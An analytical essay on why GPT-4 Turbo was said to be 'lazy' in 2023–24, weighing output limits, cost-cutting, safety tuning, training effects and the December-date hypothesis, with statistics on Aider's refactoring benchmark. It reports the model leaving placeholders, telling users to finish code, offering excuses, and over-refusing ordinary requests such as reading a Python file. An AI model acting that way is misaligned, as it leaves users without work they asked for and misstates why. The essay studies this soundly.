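GPT-4 Turbo could return at most 4,096 tokens, a small fraction of what it accepted as input. One developer found this out when a request for up to 6,000 tokens returned an error (*Gpt-4-1106-preview Context Length?*). Another, Juan, was testing the model on translation with 60,000 tokens of context and at first blamed his own code for the short results (*GPT-4 128K only has 4096 completion tokens*).

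The 4,096-token limit is a deliberate restriction on length and is easy to confuse with laziness. But a reply to Juan explained that the model has no information about the limit, so a model that hit it would stop in the middle of a sentence. A model that writes "add the remaining functions here" and then finishes its reply has not hit the limit. The jobs people complained about were also far too small to reach it. At around three-quarters of a word per token, 4,096 tokens is about 3,000 words. According to IBTimes UK, one Reddit user asked for a table of 15 rows and 8 columns, or 120 cells, and was told that this was too much data.

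The same person who explained the limit to Juan was still sure that OpenAI had trained the model to give short answers, and called it "absolutely intentional". According to another post in that thread, the November model was wordier than before up to about 500 tokens but would not rewrite a 3,000-token text at full length. If that is right, the model tended toward a certain length, writing too much on small tasks and too little on large ones. Saving money would explain only the short answers on large tasks.

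The one report of an instruction to be brief came from Mollick, who said that the ChatGPT mobile app used a different prompt, which led to "shorter and more to-the-point answers", according to Digital Trends. Small screens are reason enough for such a prompt, and developers using the API would never have received it.

#### Rumours about the architecture

In the summer, people who blamed cost savings relied on leaks about how OpenAI had built GPT-4. Sharon Zhou, who ran a start-up that helps companies build language models, told Barr that GPT-4 had been slow and accurate at first, then became faster and worse. She and others thought OpenAI was replacing it with several smaller models.

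They were talking about a mixture of experts, a design in which the network contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a gate chooses which of them to use for each input. Most of the weights are unused for any given input, so the model can be very large and still fairly cheap to run. George Hotz, a well-known hacker, said that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters (individual weights) each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) describes a later leak from SemiAnalysis, which put the model at 16 experts and about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, with two experts used at a time, but OpenAI did not comment on either claim.

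Even if the leaks are accurate, they don't support the story that Zhou and others told. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* presents the design as a choice OpenAI made when it built GPT-4. A model that used more than a trillion parameters for every token could not, on the hardware of the day, produce the roughly 8 tokens a second needed to keep up with someone reading 250 words a minute. On this account GPT-4 was already a mixture of experts in March, when users admired it, so the design can't explain why it got worse in May.

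A later change to the design could explain the complaints. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software project, speculated that OpenAI might since have merged GPT-4 into a smaller, more efficient model, but nobody has produced evidence that it did so before the summer complaints. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Barr that OpenAI seemed to be sacrificing some quality for lower cost, but added that "this isn't scientific, it's anecdotal".

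Semafor said there was no evidence that a deliberate strategy caused the autumn complaints. OpenAI denied that the laziness was intentional, though it would probably have done so either way. The later release of a model that wrote more is stronger evidence against a policy of shortening answers, unless OpenAI tried one, disliked the reaction and dropped it within three months.

### Safety tuning

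In a post on 28 November, Rohit Krishnan listed truncated tables and unread files and blamed safety work: "OpenAI has safety-ed GPT-4 sufficiently that its become lazy and incompetent." IBTimes UK reported a rumour that OpenAI was weakening ChatGPT to stop people misusing it. In February 2024, Tom's Guide said new guardrails and efforts to cut costs had probably caused some of the laziness, but it gave no source for either claim.

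Safety tuning could plausibly cause this. A company that wants a model to decline dangerous requests rewards it for declining them in training. The model learns a general tendency to decline rather than a list of forbidden subjects, and that tendency can spread to requests that merely resemble the dangerous ones, or even to ones that don't. Some of the responses Krishnan received did read like refusals. In one, the model said it wasn't allowed to read a Python file.

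In July 2023, OpenAI listed "refusal behavior" among the things it was trying to improve in new versions, along with instruction following and accuracy, although improving it could mean refusing less often. At least one update had already made GPT-4 both more cautious and briefer. The June version answered only about a quarter as many sensitive questions as the March version, and Chen and colleagues headed that part of their paper "Safer but Less Rationale" because the refusals had also become shorter.

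Safety tuning seems unlikely to explain the laziness, because the failures didn't cluster around risky subjects. People had asked for the game Pong, a list of weeks and a small table. Eric Hartford asked for a program in the language Kotlin that would stream text from OpenAI's own service, and got a list of steps for writing it himself. He said that a few weeks earlier the model would simply have written the code.

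ChatGPT's excuses also differed from typical safety refusals, which mention harm, policy or the model's limits as an AI. It mostly said that the job was too long or that the user could easily finish it. These excuses are poor evidence of the cause, since a model's explanation of why it stopped is just more generated text. But there is similar evidence against safety tuning in what fixed the problem. Several people found that it helped to tell ChatGPT they had no fingers, which does nothing to make a request seem safer.

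In the post on X quoted by TechSpot, Will DePue of OpenAI said that the company "definitely" had problems with over-refusals, and listed the laziness separately, among other "weird things". He was in a position to know whether one was a form of the other, but his post was not a formal analysis of the cause.

The June precedent also predates the wave of laziness complaints, which came in November, with a different model. GPT-3.5 answered slightly more of the sensitive questions in June than before, so there was no general tightening. Safety tuning is a good explanation of some of the changes measured that summer, especially the refusals to give opinions, but it explains at most the autumn complaints that were about actual refusals.

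A weaker version of the safety-tuning explanation is harder to dismiss. Training a model to hand sensitive questions back to the user, for instance by recommending a doctor or a lawyer, might also make it more likely to hand back tedious ones. If so, safety tuning caused the laziness as an unintended side effect.

### Training side effects

OpenAI's remarks suggest an accident in training. CIO Dive reported that the company wrote in December 2023, "Training chat models is not a clean industrial process." James Zou told CIO Dive that the reports of laziness were comparable to the unintended changes his team had measured in July. These remarks don't identify the accident, but ordinary training could produce a model that leaves work unfinished in several ways.

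#### Rewards for brevity

People often complain that chatbots ramble, so a company may reward shorter answers. Suppose a rater gives a complete 200-line program 10 points and a 30-line version with placeholders 7 points, because the outline is sound and the user can fill in the rest. If training deducts 0.02 points per line, the complete program scores 6 and the partial one 6.4, so reinforcement learning favours the partial one. If the deduction were 0.01, the scores would be 8 and 6.7, and training would favour the complete program. A modest change in one setting can therefore make a thorough model lazy, and hardly anyone would notice a difference in short answers, which have few lines to cut.

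Small tendencies also add up over a long answer. If a model had a 0.1% chance after each line of code of writing a placeholder instead of carrying on, it would finish 82% of 200-line programs. If training raised that chance to 0.5%, it would finish 37% of them, while its completion rate for 20-line programs would fall from 98% to 90%. An evaluation made up mostly of short questions could therefore miss a change that programmers found infuriating.

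Both examples are hypothetical. OpenAI has not said that it deducted points for length in GPT-4 Turbo's training.

#### What raters like

Human ratings can push in the same direction without any deliberate penalty. In the interview with Patel, John Schulman asked whether people's taste depends on how fast text appears. He said that someone waiting for each word will prefer an answer that gets to the point, while someone who receives it all instantly may not mind padding. GPT-4 was slow in 2023, and a rater watching it reproduce 180 unchanged lines to change three might well have preferred a version that showed only those three. A model trained on such choices could learn to abbreviate code generally, including code the user has never seen in full.

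Raters also tend to favour answers that look complete, so their ratings can push a model towards either fuller or more abbreviated answers, depending on who rated what. Schulman also suspected that some people hired to write or judge examples were pasting the task into a chatbot and handing in the result, which he offered as a possible reason why different companies' models sound alike. This practice could also pass on a model's bad habits, if abbreviated code from one version became training material for the next.

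In 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI explained that it often tests many small changes separately and then merges them into one updated model. Two changes that each looked harmless could therefore have a combined effect that appeared only when OpenAI evaluated the merged model.

#### Variation between training runs

Training software feeds in examples in a random order, and during reinforcement learning it also samples the model's answers at random before scoring them. The effects of this sampling can compound. If a few abbreviated programs happen to earn good scores early in a run, the model becomes more likely to write them, so more of them are scored and the habit can grow further. Another run with the same data and settings might never produce those early samples.

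In December 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT account said that models from different training runs can differ in evaluation scores and even political bias, among other things. An OpenAI developer known on X as Roon later said much the same about GPT-4o, whose personality some users wanted back. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* reports that a model's personality can shift with every run even if the data stay the same, and that recreating one is nearly impossible. Roon attributed this to random elements in training, such as reinforcement learning.

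Betker (2023), another OpenAI employee, had written almost the opposite in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. He said he had trained many generative models and was struck by how similar the runs were. In a passage that Willison reproduced, he wrote that models trained for long enough on the same data converge "to the same point", whatever their architecture or settings, so their behaviour depends only on the dataset.

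The two views are probably about different stages of training. Betker describes models that learn to approximate a huge, fixed dataset, where random differences in the order of the examples tend to average out. Reinforcement learning uses far less data, and the model generates much of it, so two runs that start with the same questions soon train on different data. Neither side published measurements, and nobody outside OpenAI could train GPT-4 twice to compare the results.

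Variation between training runs would explain how the laziness could have surprised OpenAI without any identifiable mistake on its part, and how the next run could have reduced it without anyone understanding it. But variation can't fully explain the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, because the two models had different training data. It is also almost too flexible an explanation, since it would account equally well for an unusually long-winded November model.

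#### How well an accident fits

An unintended side effect of training would explain most of what users saw. The problem appeared soon after a new model was released, affected both the API and the app, and was worst on long tasks. Changing the prompt often avoided it, and OpenAI responded by releasing new weights. Each of the other three explanations is hard to reconcile with at least one of these observations. However, the training explanation doesn't identify a specific cause, since a reward for brevity, a quirk of the raters and an unlucky training run would all look much the same from outside.

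Campbell-Moore's bug is an alternative accidental explanation. A fault in the app's software, such as a tool that wrongly reported a file as off limits, might explain some of Krishnan's failures, and engineers could have fixed it without changing the model's weights. Such a fault wouldn't explain why API customers needed a new snapshot.

No public source ties the laziness to reinforcement learning for capability, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems, for example by writing programs that pass automatic tests. In its statements, OpenAI mentions training only in general terms and doesn't name a reward. The explanation also fits poorly, because this kind of training would normally teach a model to finish its work. A program with a placeholder where a function should be fails its tests and earns no reward. The training might do little for long jobs if all the practice problems were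 short, but that is a guess, and it would make the training a failure to prevent laziness more than a cause of it.

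## The hypothesis that the model slowed down because it was December

In early December 2023, some users suggested that ChatGPT was doing less work because it was December, an idea people called the "winter break hypothesis". People tend to do less work in December and leave big jobs for the new year, and a model trained to predict their writing might have learned that pattern. ChatGPT's system prompt included the date, so the argument was that in December the model would give shorter answers and leave jobs unfinished, without any decision by OpenAI or accident in training.

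The idea fitted OpenAI's statement that it had not updated the model since 11 November, because the date kept changing even if the weights did not. It also resembled a prompting technique that works. Matei Zaharia, a co-author of the July study by Chen and colleagues, told CIO Dive that the web has writing about physics by both professors and schoolchildren, so telling a model to answer as a professor can measurably improve its answers. Telling a model the month might affect its answers in a similar way.

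The hypothesis began among users on X, and the press credited it to different people. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, Simon Willison pointed out on X that ChatGPT received a hidden date with each query. TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break'* credited Ethan Mollick with the idea that GPT-4 Turbo had learned from people to slow down in December. On 12 December, Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven". SlashGear wrote that many researchers and experts thought it highly probable, but named no researcher who had said so.

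### Lynch's test

Most of this coverage relied on one experiment by Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt. Willison reproduced Lynch's post about it. Lynch used the API to repeatedly ask GPT-4 Turbo to write the same machine learning program without libraries. He used two system prompts, one dated in May and the other in December, and collected 477 answers with each. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that if the month made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in four million tries.

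Lynch did not give a unit in the post. Saleem's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* reported the averages as tokens, while TechSpot wrote that Lynch had counted characters. Lynch must have counted characters, because GPT-4 Turbo could return at most 4,096 tokens and one of the averages is higher than that.

The cost of the test also supports the view that Lynch's averages were in characters. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* put the cost at about $28 a run. At roughly four characters per token, Lynch's 954 answers came to about a million tokens, which would have cost about $30 at GPT-4 Turbo's output price. If the averages had been in tokens, the answers would have cost about $120.

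Lynch also did not say how much the lengths varied, but the p-value implies it:

t = gap / (s × √(2/n))

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the lengths of individual answers spread around their average, and n is the number of answers per month. A p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a t of about 5.2, so with a gap of 212 characters and 477 answers per month, s is about 630 characters.

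The gap was therefore about 5% of the average length and a third of a standard deviation. If the lengths roughly followed a bell curve, a random May answer would be longer than a random December answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Two answers from the same month would typically differ by about 710 characters, more than three times the gap between the months. Lynch could detect such a small difference only because he had hundreds of answers, and his data are still compatible with a gap from 130 to 290 characters.

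The average length would also have fallen by 5% if one December answer in ten had been half its usual length and the rest had been normal, and people who got the short answers would have had good reason to complain. The figures in Lynch's post can't rule this out. They also measure only length. A program that is 212 characters shorter is missing about five lines, which could be a function or just some comments. TechRadar reported that the model was about 5% less productive, but the test didn't establish that.

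### Arawjo's reply

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, made the best-known objections. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that he called Lynch's test invalid because the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). He then ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. SlashGear reported that he could not reproduce Lynch's result and thought the gap was too small for users to notice.

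Arawjo is probably right that the lengths were not normally distributed, but this hardly matters with 477 answers per month. A t-test compares averages, and averages of several hundred answers come close to a bell curve even when the individual lengths are lopsided. The gap between the two averages was 5.2 standard errors, where a standard error (here about 41 characters) is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, limits the probability of a gap that large arising by chance to 1/5.2², or about 4%, and the true probability is almost certainly far smaller.

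The failed reproduction is weak evidence against Lynch's result because the sample was small. Ximalaya Technology Team describes a rerun with 80 answers per month in ChainForge, a program for testing prompts, and a t-test that gave a p-value of about 0.089. It doesn't name who ran it, but it was almost certainly Arawjo, who led the development of ChainForge. He presumably ran another test on the same answers.

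With 80 answers per month and a standard deviation of 630 characters, the standard error is about 100 characters, so Lynch's gap of 212 would be only 2.1 standard errors. At the usual threshold of p = 0.05, a test would detect a gap of that size about 56% of the time, a probability called the test's power. Arawjo would have needed about 140 answers per month for 80% power. A rank test, which compares the order of the answers by length and is the usual choice for skewed data, would have had about the same power.

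The rerun's result may even agree with Lynch's. A p-value of 0.089 with 80 answers per month implies a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in Lynch's test. The published account doesn't say which month's answers were shorter. If December's were, the rerun found most of Lynch's effect but had too few answers to rule out chance. If May's were, the result would be evidence against his finding.

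TechSpot reported that other people had independently reproduced Lynch's result but did not name them, and CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing it. The ChainForge rerun seems to be the only one with published numbers. Zaharia told CIO Dive that text from December might be less detailed than text from May, but that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". Random variation between answers would be unlikely to produce a p-value as low as Lynch's. But Zaharia's doubt is reasonable if he meant that other prompts or pairs of dates might not show the gap.

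The design of Lynch's test is a bigger problem than its statistics. He ran only one prompt, 477 times for each month, so his estimate is precise for that prompt but may not apply to others. He also reported only two months. Comparing two months that nobody expected to differ, such as May and June, would have shown whether a 5% gap was specific to December or whether any change to the system prompt could produce one.

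The order of the requests could also matter, because later research suggests that a fixed model can perform differently at different times of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, sent one snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. A daily cycle that varied over the week explained about 20% of the variation in its average score. They suspect that OpenAI may handle requests differently when its servers are busy, but they did not test this.

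Tschisgale and Wulff studied the time when people ask, while Lynch studied the date in the prompt. But if he sent all the May requests first and the December ones a few hours later, a difference in how the model was served could have looked like a difference between months. Alternating the two prompts would have avoided this, but his post doesn't mention the order. Tschisgale and Wulff's result shows only that the risk is plausible, because they measured correct answers to a single question.

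### What later tests of dates found

Two studies published in autumn 2026 tested many more dates on newer models. Both found that the date in the system prompt changes a model's answers, and neither found a December slowdown.

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same questions with each date in 2024, keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. Between the best and worst dates, the average model's accuracy differed by 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7.8 points on school-level maths problems and 4.8 points on programming tasks. The difference between two ordinary dates would be much smaller.

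If models had learned to do less work in December, their accuracy should have tended to fall late in the year, and different models should have got worse on the same dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for both patterns in the multiple-choice results. The typical correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, where 0 means no trend. Two models were both above or both below their own yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would give. They concluded that the date acts as noise specific to each model and set of questions.

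This is fairly strong evidence against a general seasonal pattern. However, multiple-choice questions need only a letter as an answer, so a model that left long jobs unfinished in December could still score well on them. The maths and programming tasks would be a better test, but the trend analysis did not include them.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, also measured answer length, using six open models, whose weights anyone can download, and four sets of questions. Between two ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026, the length of a model's answer to the same question changed by an average of 5% for the least affected model and 27% for the most affected. Lynch's 5% is at the low end of this range, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Zahran and colleagues counted changes in either direction. A model whose answers got longer on half the questions and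 shorter on the other half would still show a large change. Lynch compared averages, in which such changes would mostly cancel out.

Their results support a simpler reading of Lynch's test, in which the date matters because it is part of the prompt and almost any change to a prompt can change the answer. Moving the date by a single day switched about 4% of answers between right and wrong, roughly as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues likewise found that, for one model, changing the date made accuracy vary as much as rewording the system prompt. They suggest that companies may train a model with much the same system prompt throughout, which would make the model sensitive to any change in that prompt.

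Some details are more favourable to the winter break hypothesis. For the two Llama models from Meta, the month mattered more than other parts of the date, and January dates changed the smaller model's output five times as much as a typical date did. Mid-December 2024 was also among the dates that changed it most. But Zahran and colleagues measured how different the output was, and a large difference doesn't mean the model did less work. For two of the other models, the year mattered most. If models learned a habit from people's seasonal writing, it should be more consistent across models, since they all train on largely similar text.

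Dates can also make a model refuse to work. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates and found that the Llama models lost up to 36.5 percentage points of accuracy, mostly because they refused to answer, often questioning the date. The worst dates included ones in 1963 and 3846, and the system prompt also stated that the model's knowledge ended in December 2023. No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models. These results make it more believable that something in a system prompt could have caused refusals in 2023, but an ordinary December date is an unlikely cause.

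OpenAI's newer models are affected too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 through the API on seven consecutive days in December 2025. They left the system prompt empty, but the model still had the date, so OpenAI must have been adding it. Its accuracy on one set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points across the week. Repeated runs on the same day gave identical scores, which suggests that the change of date caused the variation. They did not compare that week with another month, so they did not test for a seasonal effect.

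### Whether the date caused the complaints

Lynch's test is decent evidence that the date changed the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, at least for one prompt. The case that the date caused the complaints about laziness is much weaker.

The effect is far too small to explain the complaints, unless the average hides a few badly shortened answers. A 5% cut would take about 10 lines from a 200-line program, while users complained of getting a few lines and a note to fill in the rest. Ordinary users could not have detected it, since even a careful experimenter would need about 140 answers for each month to have a good chance of seeing it. It is also unclear whether the May answers were any less lazy. Lynch compared GPT-4 Turbo only with itself, so his figures would not show whether it left gaps in its code whichever date it was given.

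The timing is also a problem for the hypothesis, because many of the complaints came on 27 and 28 November, when the system prompt still gave a November date. Supporters can reply that the American holiday season starts with Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November that year, and Semafor mentioned reports of refusals after that date. But Lynch reported no test of a November date, and OpenAI had introduced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November, which explains the timing without the season. May is also an awkward example of a month when the model worked hard, because users were already complaining about GPT-4 that spring, though that was an earlier model.

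If December had been the cause, the laziness should have largely disappeared on 1 January without any action by OpenAI. Complaints continued into January, even after that month's update, although some early January complaints may have described problems from December. Even so, in February Fortune (2024) again described Lynch's test as a possible explanation.

The date is an even weaker explanation for the laziness in the API. Many developers probably left the date out of their system prompts, and without it GPT-4 Turbo could not have known that it was December. The hypothesis could still apply to these developers if OpenAI was already adding the date to API requests in 2023, as it later did for GPT-5.1. But Lynch could change the model's answers by putting a date in his own prompt, which suggests that any hidden date did not override his.

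OpenAI could have tested this much more easily than outsiders. Its engineers could have removed the date from ChatGPT's system prompt for some users, or replaced it with one in May, and compared the answers within days. If that had fixed the laziness, the company could have made the same edit for everyone, but it released a new model instead.

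## Whether GPT-4 Turbo was measurably lazier and whether the updates fixed it

OpenAI never said whether GPT-4 Turbo left work unfinished more often than the GPT-4 it replaced, and the explanations for the complaints imply different answers. On a fixed set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo should have done about as well as the June version if users had only become more demanding, but worse, especially on long tasks, if OpenAI had shortened the model's answers, on purpose or by accident.

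### A benchmark made of cut-and-paste jobs

Late in 2023 the programmer Paul Gauthier built the only public benchmark designed to measure laziness. He develops Aider, an open-source tool for editing code by chatting with a model. He already had a set of 133 short Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of them. Those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. So he looked for bigger refactoring jobs, as he explains in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*.

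A script searched nine popular open-source Python projects for methods, which are functions that belong to a class (a bundle of related code). It found 89 long methods that could work outside their class, each in a class at least twice as long as the method. Gauthier asked the model to turn each method into a stand-alone function with the same name and to update the code that called it. The task takes little skill but a lot of copying, which users said GPT-4 Turbo avoided.

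Gauthier's test detects missing code by counting. Python can turn a program into an abstract syntax tree, in which each element of the code becomes a node. The line "return x + 1" produces several nodes (for the return, the addition, and the two things added), while a comment produces none. An answer passes if it meets four conditions:

- The edited file is still valid Python.
- The method now exists as a stand-alone function.
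- The new function has about as many nodes as the old method.
- The class is still there, and it has shrunk by about that many nodes.

Suppose the method has 200 nodes. If the model writes the function's first line, a dummy statement and a comment like "include original method body", the function has only a few nodes and fails the third condition. If the model moves the method correctly but replaces the rest of the class with a comment, the class shrinks by far more than 200 nodes and fails the fourth.

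Gauthier calls this a basic sanity check, not a rigorous test. The check never runs the program, and none of its four conditions covers the calls the model was supposed to update. But he found that the results correlated well with other signs of laziness, such as new comments containing "…".

### GPT-4 Turbo against the June version

Aider asks models to return their edits in a set format, then applies them to the file. Gauthier tested two formats. In SEARCH/REPLACE, Aider's existing format, the model copies out the lines it is replacing and then writes the new ones. In unified diffs, the standard way of showing code changes, the model puts a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add, and leaves the surrounding lines unmarked.

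The first two rows of the table are Gauthier's results, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model and tasks | SEARCH/REPLACE | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 GPT-4, all 89 tasks | 26% | 59% |
| November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, all 89 tasks | 20% | 61% |
| June 2023 GPT-4, the 64 or so tasks with files short enough for it | 36% | 82% |
| November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, the same tasks | Between 0% and 28% | Between 45% and 84% |

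With the old format, GPT-4 Turbo was 6 points behind the June version, or about five tasks. The standard error of that gap is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 89 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 89) ≈ 0.063

The gap is therefore about one standard error, and chance would often produce a gap that large. With unified diffs, GPT-4 Turbo was 2 points ahead. On these totals, the two models look about equal.

But the totals are unfair to the June version, which could handle only about 8,000 tokens at once. 28% of the files were too long for that, so it could not have scored above 72%. On the tasks that fit, it passed 36% with the old format and 82% with the new one. Gauthier gives no separate score for GPT-4 Turbo on those tasks, but it passed only about 18 tasks in total with the old format, so it passed at most 28% of the shorter ones.

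So on the tasks that both models could attempt, the June version did better with the old format by at least 8 points, again about one standard error. If GPT-4 Turbo did equally well on short and long files, the gap was 16 points, or about two standard errors. With unified diffs, the June version could have been well ahead of GPT-4 Turbo or level with it. This is mild evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was worse at finishing long edits, and much less than the complaints would suggest, particularly as Gauthier designed the benchmark to provoke GPT-4 Turbo's bad habit.

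The long files also give some support to the idea that users had become more demanding. The standard June version could not have accepted those 25 or so files, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens. People could now give the model much longer jobs, and those were the jobs where it left gaps. Complaints could have risen even if both models were equally lazy on files of the same length.

Models also left out code before GPT-4 Turbo. Aider's *Release history* records that in mid-2023 the tool got a stronger prompt telling GPT-3.5 not to skip code in its replies.

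### Failures without placeholders

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's failures did not involve the "lazy comments" that users complained about. With the old format, it failed about 71 of the 89 tasks but wrote such comments on only 12. In the other 59 or more failures, it may have dropped code without leaving a comment, changed something it shouldn't have, or written an edit that Aider couldn't apply correctly.

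Unified diffs reduced the number of tasks with lazy comments from 12 to 4, the threefold reduction in Gauthier's title. They also raised the number of passes by about 36, and at least 24 of those must have come from fixing something else, even if all 12 lazy answers had become passes. The counts of lazy answers are also small. If the format made no difference and the 16 lazy answers fell at random between the two runs, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time.

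Gauthier reports the number of lazy comments only for GPT-4 Turbo, so the report lacks the most direct comparison, which is how often each version left a placeholder on the same files.

### Why the format mattered more than the version

Changing the format raised the June version's score by 33 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 41, or about five and six standard errors. No difference between the two models was nearly as large. Gauthier suggests that a model writing a diff acts as if a program will read its output, and so is stricter than when it seems to be talking to a person. Programs that apply diffs are rigid, so the diffs in its training data would rarely contain informal notes like "add logic here". This is plausible and would explain the fall in lazy comments, but he did not test it separately.

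Part of the improvement probably came from the software around the model. Aider's prompt asked for diffs that replaced whole blocks of code instead of single lines, and editing errors rose by 30–50% without that instruction. Aider could also apply faulty diffs, such as those where the model had forgotten a comment, lost the indentation or left out a plus sign. When Gauthier switched this tolerance off, editing errors on the short exercises increased ninefold. The same model output could therefore look much less competent in a stricter tool.

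The old format may also have been at a disadvantage. In the release that added support for GPT-4 Turbo, Aider began asking for "more concise" SEARCH/REPLACE blocks. This did not lower scores on the short exercises, but it could easily encourage a model to leave out code in a long one. If the instruction was still in the prompt when Gauthier ran the laziness benchmark, it may have caused some of the laziness he measured.

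Smaller changes to the prompt also affected scores. The June version first solved 47% of the 133 short exercises on its first try and 64% after a second try, made after seeing the errors from the failed tests. In late 2023 Gauthier rewrote Aider's prompts, and the same snapshot solved 51% and 71%. These gains of 4 and 7 points from wording alone are about the size of the gap between the June version and GPT-4 Turbo on the laziness benchmark.

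Gauthier later measured the effect of format more carefully, averaging five runs for each combination of model and format (Willison 2024, *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*). He asked models for code either as Markdown or inside JSON, a rigid format for passing data between programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell from 60.5% with Markdown to 54.1% with JSON, and DeepSeek-Coder's fell from 60.6% to 51.1%, but the May 2024 version of GPT-4o barely changed (60.0% and 59.6%). Because a format can hurt one model and not another, comparing two versions in a single format may mostly measure which version suits that format better.

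### Tips, missing hands and other pleas

Gauthier also tested remedies that users recommended to each other, using a prompt that said the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and suffered from "truncated code trauma". Scores fell with both formats. Prompts about being tireless and diligent did much worse than unified diffs.

A single plea might still have helped with other kinds of task, because Gauthier put several in one prompt and tested only refactoring jobs. But his test is the only measurement of these remedies on a laziness benchmark, and it contradicts the stories on social media. People could easily have been misled, because they usually tried a plea after getting a bad answer, when simply asking again might have worked. Even with the old format, GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders on only about 13% of tasks that Gauthier had chosen to provoke them. Someone who got a placeholder,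 mentioned their missing hands and then received the full code could not tell whether the plea had helped.

### The January and April updates

OpenAI said that gpt-4-0125-preview, the January 2024 model, was "intended to reduce" laziness, but Gauthier's benchmark found it lazier than the November model. Aider kept the November model as its default. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, posted the benchmark result on its forum and said that posts on Discord, X and Reddit agreed. The user had decided against buying Cursor for a team at work because it would mean using the Turbo models.

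Cursor's developers, by contrast, found the January model much better than the November one, though still "sometimes pretty lazy". After they went back to an older prompt, one user got 400 lines of Python over four responses for a file that the user had given up on three days earlier. The developers published no scores, so their judgement is weaker evidence than Gauthier's benchmark. But they were using the model in a different product with different prompts. OpenAI's announcement had also mentioned code generation, while Gauthier's tasks mostly involve copying existing code, so the January model could have improved at writing new programs even if it got worse at moving existing code.

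The April 2024 model, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, scored 34.1% on Gauthier's laziness benchmark, "significantly worse" than both previews, according to a copy of Aider's release notes, NewReleases' *github Aider-AI/aider v0.28.0*. Aider published the result on the day OpenAI released the model. By then Aider used unified diffs for the GPT-4 Turbo models, so the natural comparison is with the November model's 61%. The 27-point gap is nearly four standard errors, too large to put down to luck. Best of AI, a site that summarises articles, reports that the April model often replaced necessary code with comments, and calls it the laziest of all the GPT-4 Turbo models.

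The release notes also say that the November model did best on both of Aider's benchmarks, and significantly better on the laziness one, so the January model must have scored below 61% but well above 34.1%. On this benchmark, each of the first two updates after November made GPT-4 Turbo lazier. The April version was the general release that developers had been waiting for since November. Radiologists also found that it did unexpectedly worse than earlier models had in published results.

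A month later, OpenAI's next model, GPT-4o, scored 62.9% on the same refactoring benchmark, according to Best of AI's *GPT-4o takes #1 & #2 on the Aider LLM leaderboards* (2024). That was about level with the November version of GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, led with 72.3%. The April drop is hard to explain if OpenAI had found a reliable fix for laziness in January.

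### Other tests of the same models

On shorter work, GPT-4 Turbo was at least as good as its predecessors. In November 2023, Gauthier found that it did significantly better than the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the first try at his short exercises. Aider reported in March 2024 that the January version solved about 54% of them on the first try, compared with 47% or 51% for the June version, depending on the prompt. Some users agreed. The Daily Dot reported that the Reddit programmer who told others they were using the new model wrong had seen no significant improvement in GPT-4 until the November version.

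The April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo did poorly on the laziness benchmark but showed no general loss of ability. All the Noises, a site about how much chance affects coding benchmarks, reports results from CRUXEval, which tests whether a model understands short Python functions. When asked which input would produce a given output, the June 2023 GPT-4 scored 69.8% and the April model 68.5%, each with a standard error of about 1.6 points. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they scored 75.5% and 75.7%. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 65.1%, lower than the April model, though it did far better on the laziness benchmark.

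Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The March 2023 GPT-4 scores 122 and GPT-4 Turbo scores 125, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)*. That page gives the January release date, so it may describe the January snapshot. The April model scores 126 in *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)*, and it got 47% on a set of hard maths problems where the earlier Turbo got 40%. OpenAI's models were therefore becoming slightly more capable while becoming lazier on Gauthier's tasks, which fits a change in behaviour much better than a loss of ability.

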